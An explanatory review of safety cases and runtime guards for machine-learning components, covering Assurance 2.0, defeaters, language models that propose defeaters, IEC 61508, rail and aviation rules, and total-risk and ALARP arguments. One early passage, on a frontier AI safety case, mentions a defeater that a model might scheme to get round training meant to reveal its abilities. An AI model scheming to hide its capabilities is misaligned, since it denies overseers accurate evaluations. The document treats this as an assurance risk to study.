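Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to consider safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. The paper does not assess a real model, and most of its probabilities are illustrative.

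Barrett and colleagues concentrated on the claim that, if an AI model enabled a new kind of attack, the developer would notice and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three others, which allow one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. A side claim states that these steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues raised two defeaters, that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks and that executives under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure.

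The argument had seven parts that needed a probability, including the side claims. Multiplying illustrative values between 60% and 90% gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts instead gave no confidence, since they totaled more than 100%. Each part would need a probability of about 99.3% to reach 95% confidence in this small fragment of a much larger safety case.

Both calculations also ignore connections between the parts. The same budget and staff might support detection, revision and shutdown, so a shortage could weaken all three at once. A more thorough case, with more claims, tends to score lower unless the assessor adjusts the result by hand.

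Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely each defeater was to be right. They assigned 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, expert roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates over up to five rounds, seeing a summary of the previous round each time. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus. It then estimated the probability of seven of the template's eight defeaters at between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the training meant to reveal its abilities.

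When they ran the panel ten times, its estimates for each defeater typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. They regard this as a strength because human experts often disagree widely. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent people. The forecasting questions also concerned events that people could later check, but nobody has a record of how often such defeaters turn out to be right.

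The rules for residual doubts caused a deeper difficulty, because Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to assess the risk of any doubt they accept but does not explain how. Here the doubt was whether monitoring would notice a new kind of attack soon enough. To assess it, engineers would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of attacks that nobody has yet imagined. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can predict such attacks, so engineers cannot assess the doubt about monitoring in the usual way. The developers of the pedestrian detector face a milder version of this problem, because they can at least sample present roads at random to put an upper limit on how common any unforeseen kind of encounter is there.

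Barrett and colleagues also found no threshold in the guidance for how strong evidence has to be, and they leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore the assessor's earlier confidence. They propose ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much the case would gain from refuting them and how much work they need. In their example, the possible gains were so small compared with the other numbers that they hardly affected the ranking. They still conclude that trying to assess confidence improves a safety case, even when the resulting figure is unreliable.

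In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the cyberattack template Barrett and colleagues started from supported its claim about new attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues had filled in an argument for that claim. Feakins and colleagues also object that many frontier AI safety cases consider only whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers in older industries also have to justify their design decisions. A search for defeaters that begins just before release has the same weakness as a safety case written after the design is finished.

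### Language models that propose defeaters

Finding defeaters by hand takes time and depends on the analysts' imagination, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. In the first published experiment, *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to act as a safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no description of the system. They used two safety cases for which people had already listed defeaters. The CERN case has 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other, a fragment about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to finish its mission, has 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

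Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with the human lists. In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It completely missed 17 of the 123. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and today's models would probably do better.

Many of the defeaters the model missed challenged an assumption hidden in a claim. One claim in the CERN case was that the protection system would stop the beam if it lost a signal at a particular frequency. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another at a similar frequency might mislead the system. The model raised no doubt about the choice of signal. This matters for learned components because the most dangerous doubts often concern an assumption the safety case doesn't argue for, such as that people stand out against the road.

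When the researchers kept asking for more defeaters in the drone case, the model produced five plausible ones that were missing from the human list. One was that birds might attack the drone and force it to use extra power dodging them, which does happen. It also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints. The experiment measured how many known defeaters the model could find, but not how many useless ones an engineer would have to read to find the good ones.

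*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) judges these methods promising but limited in coverage and still dependent on human judgement. Researchers are now automating parts of that judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review whole assurance cases, which earlier work had not attempted, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers grading the defeaters that models produce. If a company used one model to write the case, raise the defeaters and grade them, a blind spot in that model could affect all three stages. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

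### Checking a case for contradictions

Other software looks for inconsistencies in the written assurance case. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024), engineers break each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In "The detector finds pedestrians on dry roads", the object would be the detector, the property "finds pedestrians" and the environment "dry roads". A program turns the whole case into logical rules, and a reasoning engine called s(CASP) checks whether the top claim follows from them and explains why if it does not.

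Their introductory example is a safety case meant to persuade a father that a student, Tim, can safely drive his son to a football game. One claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial mentions a minor one. The game might also be outside the state that issued Tim's licence. A careful reader would notice both problems in a short case, but could easily overlook them among hundreds of statements. Murugesan and colleagues have tried the approach on an open-source drone and on cases from aviation and nuclear power.

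For the braking system, such a check could reveal that the top claim covers wet roads while all the evidence comes from dry ones, but not that the detector misses people in pale coats if nobody has written anything about clothing. Engineers also have to describe the objects and environments consistently. If one person writes "urban roads" and another "city streets", someone has to tell the software whether these mean the same thing.

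### Whether the list of defeaters is complete

Critics can accept everything in Assurance 2.0 and still ask how anyone knows the list of defeaters is complete. Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can always raise another doubt, and recommend stopping when further doubts no longer seem credible. Bloomfield and colleagues specify what follows once someone raises a defeater, but leave methods of searching for them to a separate document. They also acknowledge that hazard analysis, on which the judgement of indefeasibility may rest, can never be declared perfect.

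Adding a side claim that the list is complete does not solve the problem, because that claim needs evidence too. The realistic version of indefeasibility has the same weakness. It requires that the assessors cannot imagine information that would change their decision, so a team with little imagination could pass more easily than one that thinks of possibilities such as snow. In the drone experiment, GPT-3.5 found five plausible defeaters that were missing from a list of 20, although the case had only six claims, which gives some indication of how much careful people can miss.

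Two teams working separately could estimate how many defeaters they have missed. Suppose one finds 20 and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, which suggests that it found about half of all defeaters, so the total would be about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as they might if neither has driven in snow. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that the search was complete, though a high one can show that it was poor.

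Critics can press this objection harder against learned components because reviewers cannot read a network as they would a hand-written program, so their list of defeaters depends more on what they think to test. For a claim of one miss in 10,000 encounters, random testing gives some protection against defeaters nobody thought of, because common ones would probably cause a miss during testing. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours, no feasible test gives that protection, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the list.

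### Who writes the case and who judges it

The software that supports Assurance 2.0 treats each step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. An unchallenged case can therefore look the same on screen as one that survived years of criticism, except that it contains no refuted defeaters. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that tools could assign lower confidence to unchallenged claims, which would show where a case had been neglected. A team could get around this by raising easy challenges to every claim.

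If the developers write the case, raise the defeaters and decide which ones they have refuted, confirmation bias can affect each stage. They are most vulnerable to it when judging whether a doubt is insignificant, because a company close to launch has strong reasons to decide that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend competent outside reviewers, but observe that such reviewers usually take part only occasionally and mostly near the end.

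Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of challenge, first by the developers, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. The comparison supports the method only if the challengers have resources comparable to the developers'. A prosecutor can obtain evidence that the defence would prefer to keep, but an outside reviewer may see only the test results that the company decides to share. The developer may also decide whether its own case succeeds, whereas a defence lawyer does not decide the verdict.

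Few engineers have much experience with the method so far. According to Barrett and colleagues, no more than two of the 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. A regulator could keep the method and remove the conflict of interest by letting anyone attach a defeater but only outsiders close one. For the braking system, the company's engineers could then argue that snow is too rare to matter, but someone with no stake in the launch date would decide whether the top claim stayed unsupported.

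## Keeping learned components out of safety functions

The sixth supporting claim in the braking example is that a learned component is an acceptable choice for a safety function at all. Anyone who rejects it does not need to settle the disputes about test data, prior confidence and defeaters, because if no network performs a safety function, nobody has to write the safety case that critics attack.

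Engineers who want to keep learned components out may mean quite different policies, which lead to different cars.

| Policy | Who holds it or comes close | What it means for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: no learned component in a safety-critical role | Drafters of Europe's rail software standard, for the present | The braking system has no network |
| Guarded use: a separate guard carries the safety function | Bloomfield and Rushby | The network may control the car, but something simpler must stop it when the network fails |
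| Ceiling: learned components only up to a stated criticality | EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee | The network may back up an attentive driver but not replace one |
| Total risk: learned components wherever they make people safer overall | Adelard, for nuclear operations | The network may brake if fewer people are hurt with it than without it |

### The table behind the supposed ban

Engineers often cite IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, as a ban on AI. For example, the chipmaker Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard as not recommending AI above integrity level 1.

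The entry behind this reading is narrower. The final draft of the software part (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 1997) lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" in a table of techniques for software architecture. Other entries in the table include error-correcting codes, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which are ways for a running system to cope with faults. The entry would apply to a network that detects a failed sensor and compensates for it, but it does not clearly apply to one that detects pedestrians, because that network is not correcting faults.

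"Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". Developers may use such a technique if they record their reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees. They must do the same to omit a technique that the table highly recommends. From level 2 upwards, the table also recommends the "safety bag", a separate monitor that keeps the main computer's actions safe whether or not they are correct. Because a safety bag is a guard, the table also supports guarded use, although it is often quoted in favour of a ban.

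Other parts of the standard are a better basis for a ban. IEC requires developers to check source code against the design of each software module and to check that the values in application data are correct. If a network's weights count as code, there is no module design to compare them with, and if they count as data, nobody can say what the correct value of any one weight would be. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, also argues that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal structure engineers cannot analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but he notes that its use for safety-related software is controversial.

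The standard is close to its third edition. According to IEC (2026), voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the new scope clarifies how the standard treats AI. IEC registered part 3, on software, for formal approval in June.

The new edition sorts AI into technology classes from an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Developers can assure class I with existing safety standards and class II with extra methods that engineers can identify, but nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page from Britain's standards body, BSI, gives the draft scope of part 1. The draft covers class I, and it covers class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III algorithms but allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs them. The scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* mentions all three classes, but the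 sentence is garbled and leaves the treatment of class III unclear.

If the published edition keeps this approach, the argument will shift from whether the standard permits AI to which class a component belongs to. The pedestrian detector is in class II if the methods for testing data, monitoring and checking labels are good enough to reduce risk by the required amount. A critic who doubts that would put it in class III, so the classes don't settle the dispute over whether the methods are good enough.

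### Rail and nuclear rules

Europe's rail software standard, EN 50716, comes closer to a ban because its entry covers artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. iTeh's *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a draft amendment from April 2026, which adds guidance in response to questions about what the entry allows but changes no requirements. The amendment encourages developers to explore AI in areas that are not safety-critical and explains that the entry does not directly apply to support tools, such as a program that drafts test cases.

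The drafters name four problems that they cannot yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now under development: incomplete training data, test coverage, confirming that the network has learned the intended function, and small, deliberate changes to an input that cause errors. This wording supports a ban that lasts until methods improve. The amendment also describes what developers would have to do if machine learning implemented a function with an integrity level, which would be pointless if the drafters thought that could never happen.

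Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, does not ban learned components from safety systems, but it expects designers to justify using even an ordinary computer in one. That justification is very hard to make for a neural network, because Adelard found that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

### Giving the safety function to a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby start from three ways to make a system dependable: avoiding faults, tolerating them, and managing the failures that follow. Avoiding faults to a high standard requires understanding the component, and nobody understands a trained network well enough. They therefore rely mainly on tolerating faults, using guards that check the network's behaviour while it runs. They call this the dependability perspective.

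The trustworthiness perspective tries to assure the network itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. For the braking system, a trustworthiness argument has to show that the detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000. A pure dependability argument does not rely on the detector, so it has to show that something else will stop the car when the detector misses someone. Engineers used much the same method when they had to put bought-in software of uncertain origin into critical systems.

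Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and see merit in both. Two of their shorter papers are blunter. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls making an opaque network trustworthy "intrinsically difficult" and urges engineers to work on using AI safely instead. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) says that relying on adjustments to a model to control its own dangers is like having a fox guard a henhouse.

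A guard reduces what engineers have to prove. To assure a network directly, they must show that it behaves safely in every circumstance it might meet, whereas for a guard they must show that it recognises danger in the circumstances that do arise and can then do something safe in time. They can often make danger easier to recognise by defining a region in which the system is known to be safe. In a nuclear plant, the protection system keeps pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow within limits without needing a detailed picture of the reactor core.

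### A drone inside a fence

In Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example, a neural network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position. If the drone is about to leave the geofence, a conventional guidance system takes over and turns it back. Neither system uses machine learning.

The engineers have to establish how far inside the fence the guard must take over. For example, suppose the drone can fly at 20 metres per second, the guard takes up to half a second to react, and the drone can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. The drone could travel 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 50 while braking. If its measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the guard has to take over at least 65 metres inside the fence. Engineers can check every number in this calculation,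 and none of them depends on what the network learned.

The guard is built only to keep the drone from leaving its airspace. It does not stop the drone from hitting a crane inside the fence, and it may fail if someone jams the navigation signal. If motors or batteries fail, both the network and the guard lose control. The safety case therefore still needs either a hazard analysis showing that leaving the airspace is the main danger, or further guards against the other dangers.

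Designers can sometimes change the job so that a guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it would not need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

### How much a guard adds

If a network and its guard each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two rates to claim one failure in a million is justified only if they fail independently, and usually nobody can show that they do. Butler and Finelli objected to multiplying the failure probabilities of several programs for the same reason.

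Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way round this in 2012. They considered two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The first is complex and will sometimes fail. The second is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand. Let p be the probability that the first channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the second is imperfect. Then:

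probability that both fail ≤ p × q

A perfect second channel never fails, so both channels can fail only if the second is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that the first fails and the second is imperfect. Whether the second channel is imperfect is settled before the demand arrives, so once p is known, knowing this gives no information about whether this random demand will defeat the first channel. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied without assuming that the channels fail independently.

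In the drone example, suppose tests show that the network tries to leave the airspace on at most one in 1,000 of the occasions when it should turn back. Suppose also that assessors are 99% confident that the guard is perfect. The probability that the drone leaves the airspace on such an occasion is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Showing that the network meets its one-in-1,000 limit takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, while showing the one-in-100,000 limit by testing alone would take about 300,000.

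Three conditions limit the result:

- The guard has to be perfect for the real danger, and not merely correct according to its specification. If the specification gives the wrong boundary, a flawless program will still let the drone out.
- The figure for the network still depends on tests that represent real use, so the distributional assumption remains.
- Assessors do not know p and q exactly, and one mistake may make both worse than they think. An assessor might fear, for instance, that a wrong map misleads both the network and the guard.

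Littlewood and Rushby deal with the last problem by adding a separate probability of shared mistakes to the product. If the assessor puts the chance of such a mistake at one in 10,000, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the shared mistake, so further tests of the network hardly reduce it.

### A guard that has to see the road

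A car's guard needs information about much more than the car's position. Bloomfield and Rushby divide systems like the car's into a perception part, which builds a model of the surroundings, including other road users, and an action part, which uses that model to choose what to do. Conventional software can guard the action part well because the physics of braking and steering is known. But a guard that relies on a faulty model can approve a dangerous manoeuvre. If the detector misses a person in a pale coat, the model omits that person and the guard calculates that the road is clear.

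Giving the guard its own sensors and network would probably make the car safer, but the two-channel result would no longer help. Everyone expects a perception network to miss someone eventually, so q is 1 and the bound is p, the same as with no guard. Two separately trained networks may fail on the same hard scene, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the networks' failures are independent.

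On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. Bloomfield and Rushby use the accident investigators' record to list how the car classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser scanner) | Other |
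| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternated between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

The sensors had detected her in some form for more than five seconds, but the software never worked out a path for her. A car at 40 mph, close to the Uber car's speed, can stop in about 23 metres if it brakes hard. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. The sensors had therefore detected her about four seconds before the last moment when hard braking would have avoided the collision.

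A simpler system might have done better, because it would only need to detect that something solid was in the way or about to be, without deciding whether it was a vehicle or a bicycle. The car came with such a system, an automatic brake fitted by Volvo. Ladkin reports that it had been disabled in favour of Uber's own software, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. The crash is evidence for guards, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because the woman was crossing the road. A guard that reacted only to objects already in the car's lane might also have braked too late, while one that reacted to anything moving towards the lane would brake for many people who were about to stop at the kerb.

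Bloomfield and Rushby note that Uber's method of combining its sensors was particularly poor and that engineers now have better methods, but nobody yet knows how to assure those either.

### Crude guards, capable guards and false alarms

Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between two kinds of guard. A conventional one, such as radar connected to the brakes, can be assured but reacts crudely. A guard that uses machine learning can recognise danger earlier and respond more gently, but nobody can assure it.

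The crude guard also fails to cover some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an NHTSA study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions. The American Automobile Association found that current automatic brakes had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. One reply is that the variety of causes matters less at the last second, when a car can do little except brake or swerve. On that view, a small set of simple guards might be enough if engineers could show that the car always picks the right response.

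False alarms are the harder problem. A guard that checks the road ten times a second in a car driven 500 hours a year makes 18 million checks a year. If it wrongly detects an obstacle once in a million checks, the car makes 18 needless emergency stops a year. In the braking example, the car meets ten pedestrians a year and its detector misses one in 10,000, so the guard is needed about once in 1,000 years of driving. That is 18,000 false alarms for every real one, and the owner would switch the guard off long before it was needed.

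Engineers could make the guard wait until it detects the obstacle in three checks in a row. This removes random errors but adds about 3.6 metres of travel at 40 mph. It does not remove persistent errors, such as a radar echo from a metal sign over the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the Uber crash found that Uber's software delayed hard braking for a second because the company was worried about false alarms. At 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres in that second.

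The colour of a coat does not affect its radar echo, so in the winter example a radar guard and the camera network would at least fail for different reasons. But people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, so a guard sensitive enough to detect everyone would also react to a lot of clutter.

### Layers of guards

Nuclear plants avoid needless shutdowns by using several layers of systems. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts only if both have failed. The main safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system needs less assurance because its job is to make shutdowns rare.

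Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same structure for cars. A learned driving system comes first, then a separate safety layer that may also use learning, then a conventional emergency brake. In their example, the driving system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The safety layer also detects an obstruction, but does so sooner and changes lane.

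Suppose such conflicts happen once in 100 hours of driving, so that a car with only the emergency brake stops abruptly five times a year. If the safety layer resolves nine in ten conflicts, the car stops abruptly once every two years. Testing the layer on 29 conflicts without a failure is enough to show that it fails in at most one in ten. This is a good use of a learned component because testing can support the claim made for it.

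The emergency brake must still be good enough to support the safety claim by itself, and nobody has yet shown that a conventional one is good enough to protect pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a set of specialised guards, each assured for one narrow set of conditions, such as radar and braking for slow traffic. Another conventional component would recognise the conditions and select the right guard. They think recognising the conditions could be simple enough to assure, but the whole arrangement is a research proposal.

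The same kind of runtime check can also provide early warnings. A safety case that claims the car never hits pedestrians might also claim that it always stays at least a metre away from them. Engineers count how often each car breaks this second claim. Frequent breaches by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, and frequent breaches across the fleet suggest that the safety case itself is wrong. The count covers only people the car has detected, so it would not reveal the people in pale coats that the car missed.

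### Ceilings on criticality

Aviation authorities allow learned components in less critical functions first. EASA opened consultation on its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. Neither EASA nor the joint committee's unfinished draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, yet goes above software level C.

One reason to put the ceiling there is the amount of flying needed to show that failures are rare enough. A system failure with level C effects should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that by testing takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or a year's flying by 100 airliners. The rate for level B is about a hundred times stricter, so 10,000 airliners would have to fly for a year. The ceiling therefore falls roughly where operation can no longer provide enough evidence and confidence has to come from understanding the design.

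Whether a component stays under a criticality ceiling depends on how people use it, and that can change. A network that suggests cruising altitudes is not critical while pilots check its suggestions. If it is right for years and they stop checking, a bad suggestion is more dangerous, even though the software hasn't changed. Similarly, a pedestrian detector is less critical when it backs up an attentive driver, but drivers become less attentive when it works well.

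If a conventional guard prevents the worst outcome, the network's failure is less serious, so its required level falls and can drop below a ceiling. In practice, a ceiling therefore encourages designers to add guards. The joint technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control.

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit one of the oldest uses of neural networks in dangerous machines. The report divides an AI component into a model, which holds knowledge learned from data, and an algorithm, which queries the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is supposed to be ordinary software that existing standards can handle.

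Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a network helps to steer a machine and may keep learning while doing so. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a network in its flight controls, partly to let the pilot fly normally after losing some control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, which TR 5469 expects to be conventional software, and it sent commands to the aircraft rather than predictions that another program could examine. He concludes that publishing TR 5469 leaves the safety of adaptive controllers unresolved.

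This criticism shows a gap in one scheme, not that such controllers can never be safe, and Ladkin says protection would have to go between the controller and the parts that move the aircraft. But the example also poses a problem for guards. To judge whether a command is safe, a guard needs to know how the aircraft will respond. After serious damage, a conventional model of the intact aircraft is wrong, and a guard based on it might block the commands that would save the plane.

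Developers who want to use the report's classes under the new IEC 61508 also need TS 22440, which is unfinished. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of its third part, the worked examples, in April 2026.

### The argument from total risk

Supporters of the total-risk policy object to judging a component by its own failure rate. Leaving the component out also carries risks, and a component that fails often may still prevent more harm than it causes.

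Suppose human drivers operate the fleet of 100,000 cars and fail to brake in time in one of every 2,000 encounters. With a million encounters a year, that is 500 failures. If the learned detector serves as a backup and brakes in only half the cases the driver misses, the number falls to 250. The backup fails on half of its demands, whereas even the lowest integrity level allows at most one failure in ten. A rule that no component below that level may help to prevent harm would result in 250 more failures a year.

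The result depends on what else the system changes. If drivers pay less attention and miss twice as many people, the total returns to 500, erasing the benefit. If each car also brakes unnecessarily once in ten years, and one in 100 of these stops causes a rear-end crash, the fleet has 100 new collisions a year. A company making a total-risk argument has to measure both effects, and the change in drivers' attention is hard to measure before the system is on sale.

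In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued for allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives.

Their model assumed the cars' safety was known. In practice, someone has to show that a car is 10% safer, and showing this for deaths takes billions of miles of driving. The total-risk policy therefore helps most where existing risks are high enough to measure, such as minor injuries, and least where both people and machines rarely fail.

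The public may also reject the comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who pointed out that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even 320. On total risk alone, that drop would be a large improvement. Diess was describing how people would react, not what they ought to want, but their reaction matters because driverless cars can't save lives if they are banned after the first few deaths.

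### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more than a fall in total risk. People who create a risk must reduce it to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking each further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE also normally treats a risk as unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it exceeds a one in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers or one in 10,000 for members of the public.

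ALARP can count against leaving a learned component out. If a detector would prevent many injuries at modest cost, a company that omits it has to explain why. ALARP also counts against using the detector alone. Suppose a radar guard costs £50 per car, or £5 million for the fleet, and would prevent two deaths over the cars' lifetime. British transport officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, so the guard's benefit is £4 million. The guard costs more than that, but not grossly more, so the company should fit it. The total-risk policy would let the company sell the cars without the guard, as long as they were safer than cars without a detector.

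The limits protect individuals, whereas total deaths can fall while some people's risk rises. For example, a detector might cut a country's pedestrian deaths from 100 a year to 60, but raise deaths among wheelchair users from two to six because its training images included no wheelchair users. ALARP would require the company to collect the missing images, since that would cost little compared with four lives a year.

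Bloomfield and Rushby also base their defence of bootstrapping on ALARP. Developers must first show that the initial risk is tolerable, and critics dispute the evidence for this in the case of learned detectors.

### What exclusion costs

How much benefit a ban gives up depends on what would do the job instead. In a reactor, a conventional system can compare pressure and temperature with fixed limits and shut the plant down. A network would add little to that function, so excluding it gives up almost nothing. Adelard's total-risk argument concerns other parts of nuclear operations, where AI might, for example, keep people away from radiation.

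No hand-written program recognises pedestrians in camera images as well as a neural network does. Without the network, the car has only radar, laser scanners and a human driver. A ban would therefore prevent the deaths caused by the network's false alarms and by inattentive drivers, but lose the lives that better detection would have saved. Nobody knows which number is larger for a new system, and the case for a ban is strongest until that is known. A ban on unguarded networks is easier to defend, because it still allows a network to warn the driver, or to brake alongside a radar system that works without it.

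Sometimes there is no alternative. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost the use of all its aerodynamic controls, and its crew steered it to Sioux City using only engine thrust. Ladkin describes a system NASA later developed that could fly a large airliner this way by converting the pilot's ordinary commands into engine thrust.

Suppose a network could take over after a total loss of controls and save half the aircraft that would otherwise crash. That failure rate would be far too high for normal flight, where catastrophic failures should occur less than once in a billion hours, but in this emergency no other system on board would do better.

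The danger is that the network might take over a healthy aircraft. If controls fail completely once in 100 million flight hours, the network prevents one crash in 200 million hours. If one wrongful takeover in ten ends in a crash, wrongful takeovers must happen less than once in 20 million hours for the network to prevent more crashes than it causes. Engineers would not have to show that the network itself meets that rate, because a small conventional program could read hydraulic pressure and keep the network disconnected until the pressure is gone.
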